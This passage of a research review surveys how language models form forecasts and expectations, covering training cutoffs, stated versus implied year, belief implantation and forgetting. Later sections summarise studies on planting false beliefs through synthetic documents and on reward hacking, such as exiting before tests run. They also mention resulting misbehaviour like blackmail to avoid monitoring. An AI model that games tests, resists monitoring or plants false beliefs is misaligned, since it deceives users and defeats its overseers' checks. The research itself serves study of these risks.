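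They also changed the activations directly, inserting a pattern typical of, say, a strong preference for low prices. The first version's recommendations often changed to match the inserted belief, while the other version's results stayed close to chance. The change worked only when it covered many tokens and several layers, and even the first version didn't follow the inserted belief perfectly.

Changing the order of the earlier rounds made no significant difference to either version's accuracy. The order shouldn't matter, because the user's preferences are fixed. A model that relied too heavily on the latest choice would probably have done worse on some orders than on others, so this is indirect evidence that a fine-tuned model can avoid recency weighting. But recommending flights is very different from forecasting a series. Qiu and colleagues conclude that models can apply the skill in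 new domains, while Tsvilodub and colleagues call for tests on other tasks.

### Rewards for accurate forecasts

For most events in the news, nobody can calculate the ideal forecast. Reinforcement learning doesn't need one, because the model makes its own forecasts and receives a reward that depends on the outcome. The reward has to be highest, on average, when the model reports the probability it actually assigns to the event.

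Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, had models give a short answer and the probability q that it was right. One part of the reward was

1 − (1 − q)² if the answer was right, and −q² if it was wrong

If the answer has probability p of being right and the stated confidence is q, the average reward is 2pq − q², which is highest when q = p. When p = 0.7, a stated confidence of 70 percent gives an average reward of 0.49, compared with 0.45 for 50 percent and 0.40 for 100 percent.

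Researchers generated about 52,000 questions from news articles published up to April 2025 and trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on them. They then tested it on 302 questions about events from May to August 2025. The trained model scored higher than a 120-billion-parameter model on a measure that reflects both accuracy and the quality of the probabilities.

The results depended heavily on the reward. When Chandak and colleagues rewarded only correct answers, the model's probabilities became poor. When they used only the formula above, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40 percent of the time, because a correct but unlikely guess earned little reward. Adding a separate reward for correct answers reduced this to about 4 percent.

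Chandak and colleagues also compared training on the questions in date order with training in random order, and found no notable difference. In Fabre and colleagues' pretraining experiment, order did affect which facts a model recalled. The most recent training examples may affect forecasting skill less than they affect knowledge of particular facts. But Chandak and colleagues give no figures for their comparison, and an overall score could stay the same while particular expectations changed.

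Repeated forecasts of the same event bear more directly on overreaction. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to search the news and forecast the same event on several dates, scoring each forecast against the eventual outcome. The model loses reward if it revises its forecast too much or too little after a dramatic story.

The model, GLM-4.5-Air, trained on events from August 2025 to February 2026, all after its release, so it could not have learned the outcomes in pretraining. On events from March to May 2026, its Brier score, which measures the error in its probabilities, fell from 0.731 to 0.626. The model improved both by finding better evidence and by judging it better.

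Ye and colleagues show that a common step in reinforcement learning can undo a model's incentive to forecast honestly. Their method samples several forecasts of the same event and rewards those that score above the group's average. The standard version then divides each score's difference from the average by the spread of the scores, which depends on the outcome. If a yes-or-no event has a 70 percent chance and the sampled forecasts cluster around 70 percent, then by their formula the adjusted rewards favour a forecast of about 85 percent. They therefore left out the division. When they restored it, the model's probabilities got worse, but its most likely answer was right about as often.

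*FutureWorld* (2026) describes training that more closely resembles living through events. A model trained for eight consecutive days on predictions about real events and improved at forecasting. That is too short to show whether longer training would leave lasting expectations.

None of these scores measures whether a model extrapolates less. Chandak and colleagues removed questions with numerical answers from their news dataset, and nearly half of the remaining answers were people's names. A model could become much better at such questions and still project a rising series too far. Researchers could test for this by running Gao and colleagues' error–revision regression on *AlphaBet*'s forecasts from successive dates, or by having the trained models forecast a computer-generated series.

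### Can people be trained out of it?

Chandak and colleagues cite research on forecasting tournaments showing that people learn to forecast better with training, and that some participants, known as superforecasters, consistently outperform others. But people who get better at forecasting political events don't necessarily extrapolate less, and neither do models whose scores improve.

In the task that Gao and colleagues copied, practice alone did not help. Landier, Ma and Thesmar (2018), in *New Experimental Evidence on Expectations Formation*, analysed 270 people who made forecasts for 40 rounds. After every round, participants saw the outcome and their score, and higher scores earned them more money. They overreacted to surprises slightly more in the last 20 rounds than in the first 20, though the difference was not statistically significant. (The later paper by Afrouzi and colleagues draws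 on the same experiments, so its results are not independent confirmation.)

The researchers also told some engineering and computer science students at MIT what kind of process generated the numbers, but not how persistent it was. These students overreacted about as much as students who were told only that the process was random.

Overreaction did fall when Afrouzi and colleagues changed what participants looked at, either by drawing a line at zero on the chart or by making them click on the value from ten rounds earlier before forecasting. This fits the researchers' view that older values take effort to recall. The warning about extrapolation also reduced Qwen's overreaction without removing it, although a warning is a different kind of help from a line on a chart.

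Qwen and the people were trained so differently that their results don't show that models are easier to correct. Qwen had about 30,000 examples with exactly correct answers, while each person had 40 rounds and saw only outcomes. When values had no persistence, the correct forecast was the average, but people who saw a value 20 above average tended to predict that the next would be about 9 above. Outcomes varied so much that about a third would have been higher than that forecast, and in those rounds the feedback made the forecast look too low.

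A fairer test would show people the correct forecast after each attempt, over many more rounds. The researchers could then test them on a new kind of series or on forecasts two steps ahead, where Qwen's training worked much less well.

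## Do models trained on different periods expect different futures?

Gao and colleagues fine-tuned their model on a single decade of stock returns, so their results can't show what it would have learned from another decade. Economists study the effect of the period on people by comparing birth cohorts, groups born at about the same time. The nearest counterpart among language models is a set of models whose training data end at different dates.

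### Later releases, higher inflation

In one part of their Bank of England study, Anesti and colleagues removed the price figures from the survey prompt, leaving only a description of the respondent, the question and the answer options. They gave this prompt to a series of OpenAI's models, using the same 200 simulated respondents for each model. Because the order of the options can affect a model's choice, they used nine orders. They then plotted each model's average answer against its release date.

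The answers rose by about 3 percentage points for each later year of release. The June 2023 version of GPT-3.5-turbo, used in the main experiment, gave an average answer of about 3 percent when it was given no price figures. On that trend, a model released two years later would answer about 9 percent. British inflation, by contrast, fell from 9.2 percent in February 2023 to 3.8 percent a year later. The trend also appeared among models with the same stated cutoff of September 2021, which was before the inflation surge, although those released in early 2023 seemed unaffected.

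This apparent cohort effect is in perceptions of inflation, not forecasts, because the question was how prices had changed over the past twelve months.

Anesti and colleagues suggest that the models learned of the inflation surge through post-training. A person choosing in 2023 between an answer that put inflation at 2 percent and one that put it at 10 might well have preferred the second after a year of rising grocery bills, and training on such choices would make high answers more probable. The models would then have acquired their raters' experience of inflation. Nobody outside OpenAI can check this, because the company doesn't publish its training data.

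There are other possible explanations:

- The prompt in the study's example contains no date, so a model has to assume one. If a later model assumes that it is late 2022, then 10 percent is roughly the correct answer. The question of which year a model takes to be the present therefore matters here.
- The stated cutoff may be wrong. OpenAI could have added newer text at any stage of training, including pretraining.
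- Later models may be better at playing a household. Households tend to overestimate inflation, so a better imitation would produce higher answers even without any news of the surge. GPT-3.5-turbo had room to improve, since it missed the survey's strong rise in perceived inflation with age.

OpenAI's models with different release dates also differ in other ways, including size and training methods. Anesti and colleagues also tried six open models, with up to 30 billion parameters, whose training data ended early enough for the experiment. All six behaved poorly in some way, though the larger ones and those trained to follow instructions did better. The trend has therefore been shown only in OpenAI's models.

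### Models that stop before the Second World War

A developer who trains a model from scratch on old text has much more control over what it could have learned. In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth explain why telling a modern model to forget isn't enough. They compare such a model to a historian of the 1938 Munich Agreement, who cannot forget the war that followed.

Talkie, the largest of these historical models, has 13 billion parameters. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) say they trained it on 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases from before 1931. TypewriterLM, which Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) present in *A Language Model from 1913*, has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens published between 1700 and 1913, nearly all of them from books in Harvard's library. Göttlich and colleagues'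 Ranke-4B is a family of models with cutoffs of 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946, according to daily.dev, a news site for programmers.

The developers of Talkie and TypewriterLM measured how well their models predict descriptions of historical events, using this formula:

surprise = −log₂(probability of the text) ÷ length of the text in bytes

Levine and colleagues measured Talkie's average surprise per byte (roughly one letter) on nearly 5,000 short descriptions from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day". Surprise rose after 1930, most of all for the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues used 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines, dated from 1700 to 2025. Surprise began to rise around the cutoff for each of the historical models they plotted. For Llama-3.1-8B, a modern model, it stayed flat and fell slightly for recent decades.

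A small difference in surprise per byte is a large difference in the probability of a whole text. If the surprise of a 100-byte description rises from 1.0 to 1.2 bits per byte, the text becomes 2^20, or about a million, times less probable. But much of the difference may be due to the wording. A model of 1913 would give the word "television" a low probability whatever it would have predicted about home entertainment. Style alone had a sizeable effect when Luo and colleagues rewrote a test about everyday situations in the prose of the 1800s. The score of GPT-1900, another historical model, rose from 32 to 36 percent, while that of the modern Qwen3-4B fell from 66 to 54 percent. The surprise curves show that the models had seen little or no text about later events, but not what the models expected instead.

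The AI news site The Decoder quotes some of Talkie's predictions. When asked about a second world war, Talkie predicted that none would come because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away". The same answer included warnings of "smouldering animosities" in Europe and of possible conflict between China and Japan or between Italy and Yugoslavia. For 2026, Talkie predicted a Europe covered in railways, with a billion people who spend the winter in Paris and the summer in London. It also predicted that steamships would take ten days from London to New York.

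The fastest liners of 1930 already crossed the Atlantic in about five days, so the steamships Talkie predicts for 2026 are slower than those of its cutoff year. Its answer resembles nineteenth-century writing about the future more than anything from the late 1920s. Talkie's training data go back well before 1930, and the books Levine and colleagues show as examples of its post-training material date from 1859 to 1914. A 1930 cutoff therefore doesn't give a model the outlook of someone living in 1930, who would have given more weight to the recent past than to steamship timetables from 1870.

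These are also single answers. Nobody has reported how often Talkie would predict peace if asked a hundred times in different words, and we would need to know that before calling the prediction a belief.

### Leaks from the future

Talkie has some information from after its training cutoff. Asked who was president of the United States in 1936, it named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed several New Deal laws, with some of the dates wrong. (The text of the launch post attributes this answer to an earlier 7-billion-parameter model, but the caption attributes it to the final one.) Levine and colleagues add that the final model also reproduces some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany, but it answered that no second world war was coming. Leaked information can evidently affect some answers and not others, so a forecast that shows no sign of later information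 doesn't prove that the training data contained none.

Most leaks come from wrong dates. An old book may contain a modern preface, for example. Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to library catalogues that may date a journal by the year of its first volume. A journal founded before 1913 can therefore bring in volumes from decades later. The Ranke developer said online that the team drops documents with doubtful dates and assumes the latest date when there are several possible ones (vintermann and DGoettlich, 2025).

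Leaks seem to be rare. Luo and colleagues asked the historical models about 1,744 events, and even on lenient scoring no model could explain more than 1 percent of those after its cutoff. This is limited evidence, because most of the models could explain few of the earlier events either. On lenient scoring, the chat version of Talkie explained 53 percent of the events before its cutoff, but no other model explained more than 21 percent. On strict scoring, which also required the right year, Talkie explained 34.5 percent and the best version of TypewriterLM explained 6.2 percent.

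Leaks can also occur during post-training, as in the Bank of England study. Levine and colleagues used Claude to judge Talkie's answers and to hold practice conversations with it, and they accept that this inevitably makes Talkie's behaviour less true to the period. After this stage, the 7-billion-parameter version answered in lists. Luo and colleagues were stricter and built TypewriterLM's example answers almost entirely from words in the source documents, but they warn that modern social values could still have leaked in without their tests detecting it.

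Ranke-4B is the family best suited to a cohort comparison. The worst of the Depression falls between its 1929 and 1933 versions, so asking both about future stock returns would nearly repeat *Depression Babies* with models. Göttlich and colleagues report that models with a fixed cutoff reproduce the beliefs of their period more reliably, but they give no figures in that article.

### A new cutoff every year

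Finance researchers have built families of models with a new cutoff every year, mainly to test trading strategies without hindsight. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of ChronoGPT that can follow instructions, with cutoffs from 1999 to 2024. *DatedGPT* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces twelve models with cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (Kelly, Schwab and colleagues, 2026) presents the largest family, with up to 4 billion parameters.

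Kelly and colleagues trained one model on web text in date order and saved a copy after each year of text, so the copies resemble one person interviewed once a year. Yan and colleagues trained each of their twelve models from scratch, so those are more like different people.

No study seems to have compared what language models with different cutoffs predict for the same future year. Existing comparisons mostly measure which model is more accurate. Yan and colleagues, for example, had their models classify about 61,000 headlines as good, bad or neutral for a company's share price. When a model's training data ended the year before the headline, a rating one standard deviation better was associated with a next-day return 0.28 percentage points higher. With the 2024 model, which had the benefit of hindsight, the figure was 0.33. This test isn't designed to measure whether a model from 2014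 is gloomier than one from 2024, but Yan and colleagues provide a website where anyone can ask models from different years the same question.

In the closest study, *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) gave ChronoGPT and DatedGPT models only a date and asked whether US economic growth in that quarter was above or below 2 percent. They did this for 100 quarters from 2000 to 2024. Their score is the probability that a randomly chosen high-growth quarter gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen low-growth one, so guessing gives 0.5.

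The ChronoGPT model with a 2011 cutoff scored 0.60 on the quarters from 2012 on, whose outcomes it couldn't have known. Arunkumar and colleagues attribute such scores to the models' prior assumptions about dates and eras. So a model can have expectations about years beyond its data, and these can be right more often than not, either by luck or because growth comes in long phases.

They could not tell whether those expectations depend on the cutoff. To test this, they compared models with consecutive cutoffs on the quarters that only the later model's training data could have covered. Each comparison had only 16 to 20 quarters, and the uncertainty intervals were at least 0.61 wide on a score that runs from 0 to 1, so the results are consistent with almost any difference between the models.

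The evidence is better for models that forecast numbers and use no language. In *Does Training on Future Data Pay?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) used small models trained on stock returns, with a separate version for each year-end cutoff. They gave different versions the same past returns and compared the forecasts. For one model, moving the cutoff a year later, past the date of the forecast, changed the sign of the predicted US return in 27.9 percent of months.

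The later versions usually made worse forecasts, even though they had trained on data from the months they were forecasting. On average across the US comparisons, an extra year of data from before the forecast date reduced the error by 0.7 percent of a simple benchmark's error, while an extra year from after that date increased it by 5.7 percent. This may be because the later data contained patterns that didn't apply to the earlier period. A person who grew up in one kind of market might make the same mistake when forecasting another.

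However, the researchers trained each version independently, so some of the reversals may be chance differences between training runs. They could estimate how many by training two versions on the same data and counting how often the forecasts disagree.

### Ignorance or overweighting

Even if a model with a 2023 cutoff clearly expected more inflation than one with a 2020 cutoff, that would not show that the later model gives too much weight to the surge of 2021 to 2023, because the earlier model has no information about the surge.

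Two forecasters who weight every year equally can still disagree if their data end in different years. For example, each might predict the average of the last thirty years of inflation. The first has data to 2020, with an average of 2 percent, so it predicts 2 percent. The second has data to 2023, with 27 years at 2 percent and the last three at 6 percent, so it predicts 2.4 percent. Only a gap larger than 0.4 points would be a sign of overweighting recent years.

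The human studies avoid this problem because they compare people at the same date, when everyone can look up the same history. Talkie's forecast of peace reflects ignorance in this sense, because its training data contained no text about the 1930s, apart from any leaks.

Models with different training cutoffs also differ from each other in a different way than people of different ages do. A 30-year-old and a 65-year-old have both lived through recent years, but only the older one lived through the decades before that. Two models with cutoffs in 2013 and 2024 share the distant past, and differ in whether their training data covers the years after 2013.

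A closer match to birth cohorts would be two models with the same cutoff, one trained on text from 1960 onwards and the other on text from 1990 onwards. Both would learn the basic facts about the inflation of the 1970s, because people kept writing about it, but only the first would learn from text written at the time. If the two gave different forecasts, ignorance of those facts would be a much weaker explanation. The yearly families can't provide this comparison because their members have different cutoffs.

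### Do better-remembered periods carry more weight?

A single model is also more accurate about some periods than others. In *Total Recall?*, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without internet access, for US economic figures for every quarter since the 1940s. They asked each question ten times and averaged the answers. The table shows the results for inflation and unemployment, in percentage points. The typical error is the root mean squared error, which gives large errors more weight.

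| Decade | Recalled minus actual inflation | Typical error, inflation | Typical error, unemployment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1940s | +0.05 | 1.41 | 0.67 |
| 1950s | +0.66 | 1.46 | 0.36 |
| 1960s | +0.28 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| 1970s | +0.98 | 1.19 | 0.27 |
| 1980s | +0.59 | 0.91 | 0.12 |
| 1990s | +0.01 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| 2000s | +0.07 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 2010s | +0.06 | 0.15 | 0.07 |

Recall was much better from the 1990s onwards. More text survives from the internet era, which could explain the improvement, but Crane and colleagues caution that the economy was also more volatile before then. A model that recalls only a smoothed version of history makes larger errors when the figures fluctuate more. The 1960s support their caution, since Claude recalled inflation in that fairly calm decade about three times as accurately as in the 1970s, even though the 1970s are more recent.

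For most of the variables, Claude's recall errors roughly doubled over the year or so before its cutoff of April 2024, perhaps because books and academic papers about those months did not exist yet. When Crane and colleagues asked about quarters after the cutoff, Claude's forecasts continued smoothly from the last values it had learned, even though it recalled those months less accurately than the years just before them. That is sensible forecasting, and it suggests that how accurately a model recalls a period is a poor measure of how much the period influences its forecasts.

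Poor recall can also distort a forecast without any overweighting. Suppose Claude predicted inflation as a plain average of the rates it recalls for all eight decades. Its figure for the 1970s is a full percentage point too high, and its figures for several other decades are somewhat too high, so its forecast would be about a third of a point too high. To someone who saw only the forecast, this would look like overweighting of the 1970s.

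Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026), in *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, found that models that better remembered how similar past questions had turned out made smaller forecasting errors. They tested four leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on questions from the betting site Polymarket. For each question, they found the ten most similar past questions, checked whether each model remembered the outcomes, and compared different models' forecasts on that same question. The pattern disappeared when they matched each question with unrelated past events instead.

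False memories went with the largest increases in forecast error. When a model's memories of two of the ten similar cases were wrong rather than partly right, the squared error of its forecast was about 0.04 higher, on a scale where a forecast of 50 percent always scores 0.25. When the model had no memory of those two cases, the error was only about 0.013 higher. We would expect this if models base their forecasts on the precedents they recall, since false memories would not affect a model that ignored them. But Bhaskara and colleagues say their study is observational. A model with little training data on a subject may both misremember its history and make poor forecasts about it, without the first causing the second.

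The size of an error also doesn't show its direction. To measure how much a remembered event affects forecasts, researchers would have to check whether the forecasts lean towards what the model recalls. If the model wrongly remembers that the governing party won three recent elections, it should overestimate the governing party's chance of winning the next one.

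## Does fine-tuning change what a model expects, or only what it says?

After training on newspaper reports from the 1970s, a model may forecast higher inflation because it now expects higher inflation, or because it has learned to give higher numbers when asked for a forecast. These are the same thing in the learner with one adjustable number, since it reports the only number it has. A language model has billions of weights, and fine-tuning can change its answer to a direct question while leaving much of its other behaviour unchanged.

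### The stated year and the implied year

One simple test is which year a model treats as the current one. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, from a group at Stanford, compares two measures of this. The stated year is the average answer to ten prompts that ask for the current year or for a story that begins with it. The implied year is the first year for which the model is more likely to continue an opening such as "In 2024 there" with a present or future verb than with a past one.

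Pretraining determines the implied year. In 13 models that had only been pretrained, it differed by an average of 0.85 years from the year their training data ended. OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, was pretrained in two stages, and the implied year of its 1-billion-parameter version moved from 2021 after the first stage to 2023 after the second. Counting how often each year appeared with each tense in the text of the two stages showed a similar shift without using a model. Post-training hardly changed the implied year.

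The stated year becomes stable only with supervised fine-tuning. After pretraining, the same model's answers to the ten prompts averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years. After supervised fine-tuning, it answered 2023 every time. To find out why, the researchers repeated the fine-tuning with altered data. When they removed every example that contained a year, the model still answered 2021 every time. When they added a constant to every year in the data, the stated year moved by almost exactly that constant. Learning to follow instructions therefore made the answers consistent, and the years in the examples largely determined which year the model gave.

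The researchers made eight of these year-shifted models, each with a different target year. They also tried putting the target year in the prompt of a model fine-tuned to use such prompts.

| Target year | Stated, after year-shifted fine-tuning | Implied, after year-shifted fine-tuning | Stated, with the year in the prompt | Implied, with the year in the prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1988 | 1988 | 2020 | 1988 | 2022 |
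| 2005 | 2005 | 2020 | 2005 | 2020 |
| 2008 | 2008 | 2020 | 2008 | 2020 |
| 2017 | 2017 | 2020 | 2017 | 2020 |
| 2029 | 2030 | 2029 | 2029 | 2029 |
| 2041 | 2041 | 2040 | 2041 | 2024 |
| 2058 | 2058 | 2050 | 2058 | 2030 |
| 2223 | 2223 | 2022 | 2223 | 2023 |

Over 351 target years from 1900 to 2250, the prompt produced the right stated year 94.6 percent of the time but the right implied year only 1.7 percent of the time. Without the special fine-tuning, the figures were 50.7 and 1.4 percent. The implied year always stayed between 2019 and 2030, so it was right only for targets close to the model's own year.

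After fine-tuning on shifted years, only one of the eight models matched the implied year exactly, though the models for 2041 and 2058 came close. Over the whole range of years, however, those two models' verb probabilities fitted the target worse than if they had always given past and future verbs equal probability.

Larger models show the same gap, with exceptions. With the year in its prompt, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 always stated the right year and implied it 53 percent of the time, the best result of any model. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 implied the right year more often than it stated it, 40 percent of the time compared with 23 percent.

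The researchers could change either year by editing the model's weights directly, but an edit that changed one left the other almost unchanged. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, they found that the verb depended on a single direction in the activations at the year's last token, but they found no such consistent location for the stated year.

A model that says the current year is 2041 but writes about 2030 as the future has no single belief about the date. If simple counts of phrases give nearly the same implied year as the model's verbs, those verbs may reflect little more than grammar, so the implied year is not clearly a truer belief than the stated one.

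In the Bank of England survey, later OpenAI models may have given higher answers because they assumed a later date. Post-training can change a model's stated year without changing the implied one, and it is still unknown which of the two affects an answer about inflation.

### How deep does an implanted belief go?

Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) aims to change more than a model's answer to one question. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how far it succeeds on 24 false claims, using Llama 3.3 70B for most experiments. For each claim, they trained the model on 40,000 generated documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They compared SDF with persuasive prompting and direct editing of the weights, and judged the depth of a belief by how widely the model applied it, how well it held up under challenge and how the model represented it internally.

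Generality is whether the model uses the claim in tasks that don't mention it. One false claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial kitchen, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly hot ovens wear out. Both SDF and the prompt led models to use most of the claims in such tasks, but editing the weights mostly failed to do so.

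Robustness is whether the model keeps the claim when someone challenges it. The researchers told the model that its training had included something false and that it should reason from first principles. They also had it look for errors in a text that asserted the claim, and had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the claim over four turns. The SDF models usually held their position and sometimes tried to convince Claude. Having Qwen3-32B reason longer before answering, up to about 1,200 tokens, made little difference.

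Claims that contradict basic knowledge were more fragile. A model that had learned that gravity follows an inverse cube law (the real law is inverse square) used the false law to solve physics problems, but identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text.

Models abandoned beliefs set by a prompt much sooner. Models told to pretend that a claim was true answered direct questions accordingly, but often dropped the claim when told to examine their own reasoning. The SDF models behaved differently, which is some evidence that they were not just pretending.

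Sutradhar and Roger tested whether training could make a prompted belief last. They trained Qwen3-8B to treat any claim in a marked part of its prompt as true. On simple questions about claims it had not seen in training, the share of answers that relied on the claim without mentioning the prompt rose from 9 percent to 86 percent when the training covered 10,000 claims. But when a user objected twice and cited reliable sources, the model stopped endorsing these claims more often than models that had learned them through synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF). With the larger Qwen3.6-27B, about 90 percent of answers followed the claim, but at most 20 percent did so without citing the prompt.

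The third measure, internal representation, is whether a model's activations for the claim resemble those for known truths. Slocum and colleagues trained a simple classifier on activations to separate true statements from false ones, then applied it to the implanted claims. After either SDF or the prompt, the classifier usually labelled the false claim true and the real fact false. For a stricter test, they trained classifiers on an 8-billion-parameter model's activations to tell implanted falsehoods from true statements, some of them also implanted. The table gives the results for SDF.

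| Kind of claim | Example | Did the stricter classifier detect it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Event after the knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | No |
| Event before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | In 2 of 5 cases |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Yes |
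| Contradicts basic knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Yes |

The classifier's success at detection doesn't prove that the model disbelieves what the generated documents said. Those documents contained more words of surprise than ordinary web text does, for example, and the classifier may have relied on traces of that difference.

On most measures, the probability the model assigned to a claim before fine-tuning explained about 60 percent of the variation between claims in how well fine-tuning worked. The model's ratings of the claims' plausibility predicted this less well.

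A forecast most resembles the first kind of claim in the table. Pretraining data doesn't include next year's inflation, so there is no known outcome to overturn, though the model may already have an expectation. But SDF teaches a model that something happened, whereas an expectation assigns it a probability. The experiments don't show whether the same method could teach a model to assign a 30 percent probability to 8 percent inflation in 2027, rather than treat it as a fact.

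### Repeating a claim or using it

The variety of the training documents affects whether a model uses a claim or merely repeats it. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied how many different instructions they used to generate them. The least varied set consisted of paraphrases of one description, while the most varied included many kinds of news story, textbook and academic paper. Models trained on either set did about equally well on direct questions, but variety greatly improved their use of the claim in related reasoning.

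If the imaginary model had trained on a thousand rewordings of one report about 1970s inflation, its stated forecast would be weak evidence of a wider change in what it expects. Reports about wages, mortgages, strikes and shopping would give it more ways to connect inflation with other things.

*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports weaker effects from SDF. Documents about factory farming, the gig economy and excessive medical diagnosis changed a model's attitude when it was asked directly about those subjects, but not its behaviour on practical tasks. Training on liberal or conservative conversations did change behaviour on a practical task, a test of gender bias. Slocum and colleagues mostly implanted single facts that determine the right answer to a task, such as an oven temperature. A document about the gig economy gives a model much less guidance on what to do,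 which may explain part of the difference in results.

A model can also learn to play a character convincingly without adopting the character's view of the facts. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) found that fine-tuning a model to speak as a character often had little effect on which statements its activations represented as true. Training on narrowly harmful examples, which can make a model misbehave much more widely, did shift these representations, including on subjects well outside the training. A third method, open character training, began to change them too in a larger model. Fine-tuning a model on the words of a 1970s economist could therefore teach it to imitate a worried forecaster, change what it expects, or do something in between, and the transcripts alone might not show which.

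### Adding an association and overturning one

Another way to test a belief is to see how it affects what a model learns next. Someone who believes that government deficits cause inflation will draw a different conclusion from news of a deficit than someone who doesn't. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) tested whether implanted beliefs affect later learning in this way. Its subject was reward hacking, or getting a high score on a task by cheating, for instance by making a program exit before its tests run.

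Models that learn to cheat on programming tasks can start to misbehave in unrelated situations, such as by blackmailing someone to avoid being monitored. Earlier research had shown that using a prompt during training that describes the cheating as acceptable can prevent this. Jose and Stastny tested whether SDF before reinforcement learning could also prevent it. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to help developers find flaws, then used reinforcement learning on 103 programming problems whose faulty tests rewarded cheating.

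Before the reinforcement learning, SDF seemed to have worked. The model spoke well of reward hacking, approved of its own cheating, and defended this view in debate. But after it learned to cheat, it misbehaved more than a model that was never trained on the documents. The four runs with SDF scored 0.37 to 0.55 for misbehaviour on a scale from 0 to 1, and the five without it scored 0.25 to 0.36. The prompt, by contrast, kept the model's score close to that of models that never learned to cheat.

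Jose and Stastny tried the same method on a link that the model did not already have. They trained it on about 19,000 documents that described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. After the same reinforcement learning, the model cited consequences much more often when explaining its ethical choices. Neither the documents nor the reward hacking had this effect alone. In this case, the implanted belief did influence what the model learned from later training.

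Jose and Stastny conclude that SDF can add a new association more easily than it can overturn an old one. The results of Slocum and colleagues support this, since the most fragile beliefs they implanted contradicted basic knowledge. The implied year may be another example. A model with a target of 1988 has to expect "will" after "In 2005 there", even though its pretraining data contained a huge number of past-tense sentences about 2005. With a target of 2041, most of the years whose tense has to change appear far less often in that data. That would explain why fine-tuning came closer to the target for 2041. It would not by itself explain the failure at 2223, where the shifted data may have contained too little about the years just after 2023.

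*Shallow Beliefs* doesn't cleanly compare old links with new ones, because the documents that excused cheating also introduced a new link between cheating and helpfulness. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents may also have strengthened the old link with misbehaviour, in which case SDF had a strong effect in the wrong direction. The paper used one model and one set of tasks, and its documents contained 200 million tokens, far fewer than the trillions used in pretraining. A larger or better-designed set of documents might have worked.

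The distinction suggests that, in forecasting, teaching a model about a new central bank is easier than stopping it from associating oil shocks with inflation. After training on enough documents, the model might deny the association when asked but still raise its inflation forecast when oil prices jump.

### Fast suppression and slow forgetting

In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to an old expectation when fine-tuning makes a model stop expressing it. They used an artificial language whose rules they knew completely. Its sentences have four levels of structure, and at each level a symbol can take any of several equivalent forms, much as a greeting can be "hello" or "good morning". In the main experiment, each symbol had six forms. The researchers pretrained the model on the full language, then fine-tuned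 it on text that used only three of the six.

At first the model used the removed forms about half the time. Every batch of fine-tuning text pushed it away from them, and it soon almost stopped producing them. But it still treated them as equivalent to the permitted forms. When the researchers replaced a permitted form in the context with its removed equivalent, the model's activations barely changed, and it still predicted the rest of the sentence about as well as possible. It began to treat the removed forms as different only after training for orders of magnitude longer.

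Luo, Lee and colleagues explain the two speeds by how the weights move. If successive updates push a weight in the same direction, the distance it travels is proportional to

learning rate × number of steps

If the updates vary randomly in direction, they partly cancel out, and the typical distance is proportional to

learning rate × √(number of steps)

Suppose each update moves a weight by 1 unit. If every update goes in the same direction, the weight moves 100 units in 100 steps. If the directions are random, it typically needs about 10,000 steps to move that far. The consistent updates suppress the behaviour, while random differences between batches slowly damage the representation, even though nothing in the data specifically trains the model to forget it.

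If this explanation is right, tripling the learning rate should cut the time needed for suppression to a third and the time needed for forgetting to a ninth. The results at three learning rates fitted this well. A lower learning rate should also delay forgetting more than suppression, so a model fine-tuned at a low rate can spend longer in the state where it no longer says something but still represents it.

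In another test, the researchers changed the training so that it stopped lowering the probability of forms that were already very improbable. Suppression then levelled off, but the representations decayed on the same schedule as before, as expected if random movement causes the decay. Pulling the weights back towards their pretrained values delayed or prevented the forgetting without affecting the suppression. Strong weight decay sped up the forgetting.

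The hidden knowledge also made relearning easier. When the researchers returned a model to the full language soon after suppression, it recovered the removed forms at the three higher levels faster than a new model learned them. It had no such advantage at the lowest level, which a new model learned almost at once, because it first had to undo the suppression. After much longer fine-tuning, the advantage at the higher levels was mostly gone.

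A small model of English and French behaved similarly. When fine-tuned on English alone, it almost stopped writing French well before step 100, but its representations of French sentences began to break down only after about step 100. If the researchers brought French back before then, the model recovered it immediately. Two Qwen programming models, with up to 1.5 billion parameters, showed the same separation only in limited cases.

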